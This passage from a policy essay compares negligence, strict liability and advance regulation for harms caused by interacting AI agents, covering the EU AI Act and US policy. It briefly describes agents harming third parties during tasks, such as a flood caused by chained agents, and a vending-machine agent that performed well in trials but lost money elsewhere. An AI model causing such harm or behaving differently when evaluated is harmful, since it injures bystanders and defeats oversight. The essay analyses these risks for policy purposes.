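A duty to investigate would remove the advantage developers gain from not knowing about risks. The Institute for Law & AI recommended a duty to test for emergent capabilities, meaning abilities nobody deliberately built into a model, and to include agents' behaviour in those tests. Legislators could also restrict the use of test results in court. American law similarly keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about transport accidents out of lawsuits for damages. Under such a restriction, companies might investigate more freely, but victims would lose some of their best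 evidence.

### Rules made in advance

Ramakrishnan concludes that the United States urgently needs advance regulation, in which the government or credibly neutral experts make sure that developers investigate and reduce risks. Such rules can require a test before anyone is injured and do not depend on a victim with a provable claim. Government evaluators working inside several companies, as the SAFE draft proposes, could in principle test those companies' agents against each other, which the companies have little reason to arrange themselves.

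The European Union has the most developed law of this kind, the AI Act, but legislators drafted it before agents were in wide use. Most of the Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those intended for use in education or the courts. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The Act might therefore impose few duties for a purchasing agent that could bankrupt a bakery. The high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

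The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose the greatest risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers of these models can comply and requires extensive precautions against misuse. Those duties apply to the model inside an agent, but they were not designed for interactions between different companies' agents.

Gardhouse and colleagues trace the difficulty to the Act's assumptions. The Act treats AI systems as having clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, and it gives separate duties to the model's provider, the finished system's provider, and the deployer. But agents acquire new tools and tasks after release. They also widen the information gap between these companies, because a model's developer may know little about where its customers' agents are working.

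Lawyers call this the problem of "many hands", where so many people contribute to a result that no one is clearly responsible for it. The Act relies largely on companies passing information to each other, which Gardhouse and colleagues consider inadequate for agents. In the flood case, even if all three developers had supplied accurate documents about their own agents, none of those documents would have described the combination, because the orchestrating agent did not choose its partners until the day of the accident.

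An Anthropic experiment shows another weakness of approval in advance: a system can do well in a trial and badly elsewhere. Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and Claude lost money. The company later tried better models and added a second agent as chief executive, and results in its own offices improved substantially. At *The Wall Street Journal*'s offices, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A regulator that had seen only the trial in Anthropic's offices might have approved the system.

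Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that regulators could react quickly. National authorities share enforcement with the EU's AI Office, and agents make it harder to tell which of them should act. Governments have also struggled to hire enough technical experts. Advance rules for interacting agents would therefore need tests before release, continuous monitoring, and a regulator with authority over multiple companies' systems at once.

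### The Trump administration's preference for lawsuits

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that developers should be "liable for what they build and generate". President Trump, who has rejected new safeguards, also wants the Justice Department to intervene if models get out of control, as Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

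There is a reasonable case for relying on negligence law. It already applies to every developer and lets each one choose the cheapest effective precautions. Detailed rules can take a long time to come into force, as the delays to the EU AI Act show, and can be obsolete by then.

Critics reply that existing law falls short of what the administration expects of it. Legal experts told Eastland that current cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak to hold anyone accountable for an agent's actions. Few precedents establish who pays for the harm or how careful a developer must be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it was unsettled whether AI companies have a legal duty to secure their models so that they don't contribute to harm.

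Taken literally, Bessent's principle would make developers strictly liable for whatever they build. That goes well beyond current law, under which a careful developer is not liable and even a careless one usually isn't if a stranger has lost only money. Read this way, his statement supports something like Trahan's draft.

The administration has also started to supervise developers in advance. On 9 October its new Super Intelligence Force told them to disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm, or face unspecified consequences. Hashim and colleagues report that it has since given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They write that a Senate bill requiring approval before a model's release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. Without a statute, though, a company cannot easily tell what it must do or how to challenge an order.

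### The three settings compared

| Setting | Negligence | Strict liability | Advance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-company group | The victim must prove what the developer should have done | One company pays without proof of carelessness | Can require group tests, if the rules cover internal use |
| Cross-company chain | The victim must prove which companies were careless | Carelessness drops out, but the victim must still trace the harm | Can require logs, joint tests and compatible safeguards |
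| Open population | Often nobody was careless | Victims may have thousands of defendants, and too many agents may remain | Can limit the whole group, if someone has authority over it |

Strict liability has the clearest advantage when all the agents in a group come from one company. Even then, the statute would have to cover financial loss and unreleased models to help a victim like Hugging Face. In a chain of agents, strict liability would be much more useful if developers also had to keep records of handoffs. In an open population of agents, compensation can't do much good without limits on the group, which an exchange, platform or regulator would have to enforce.

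A law that combines liability with advance regulation must also specify whether official approval protects a developer from being sued. Developers that pay for government testing will probably ask for this protection. If evaluators tested each agent only on its own, the protection would leave people harmed by an interaction between two approved agents with nobody to sue.
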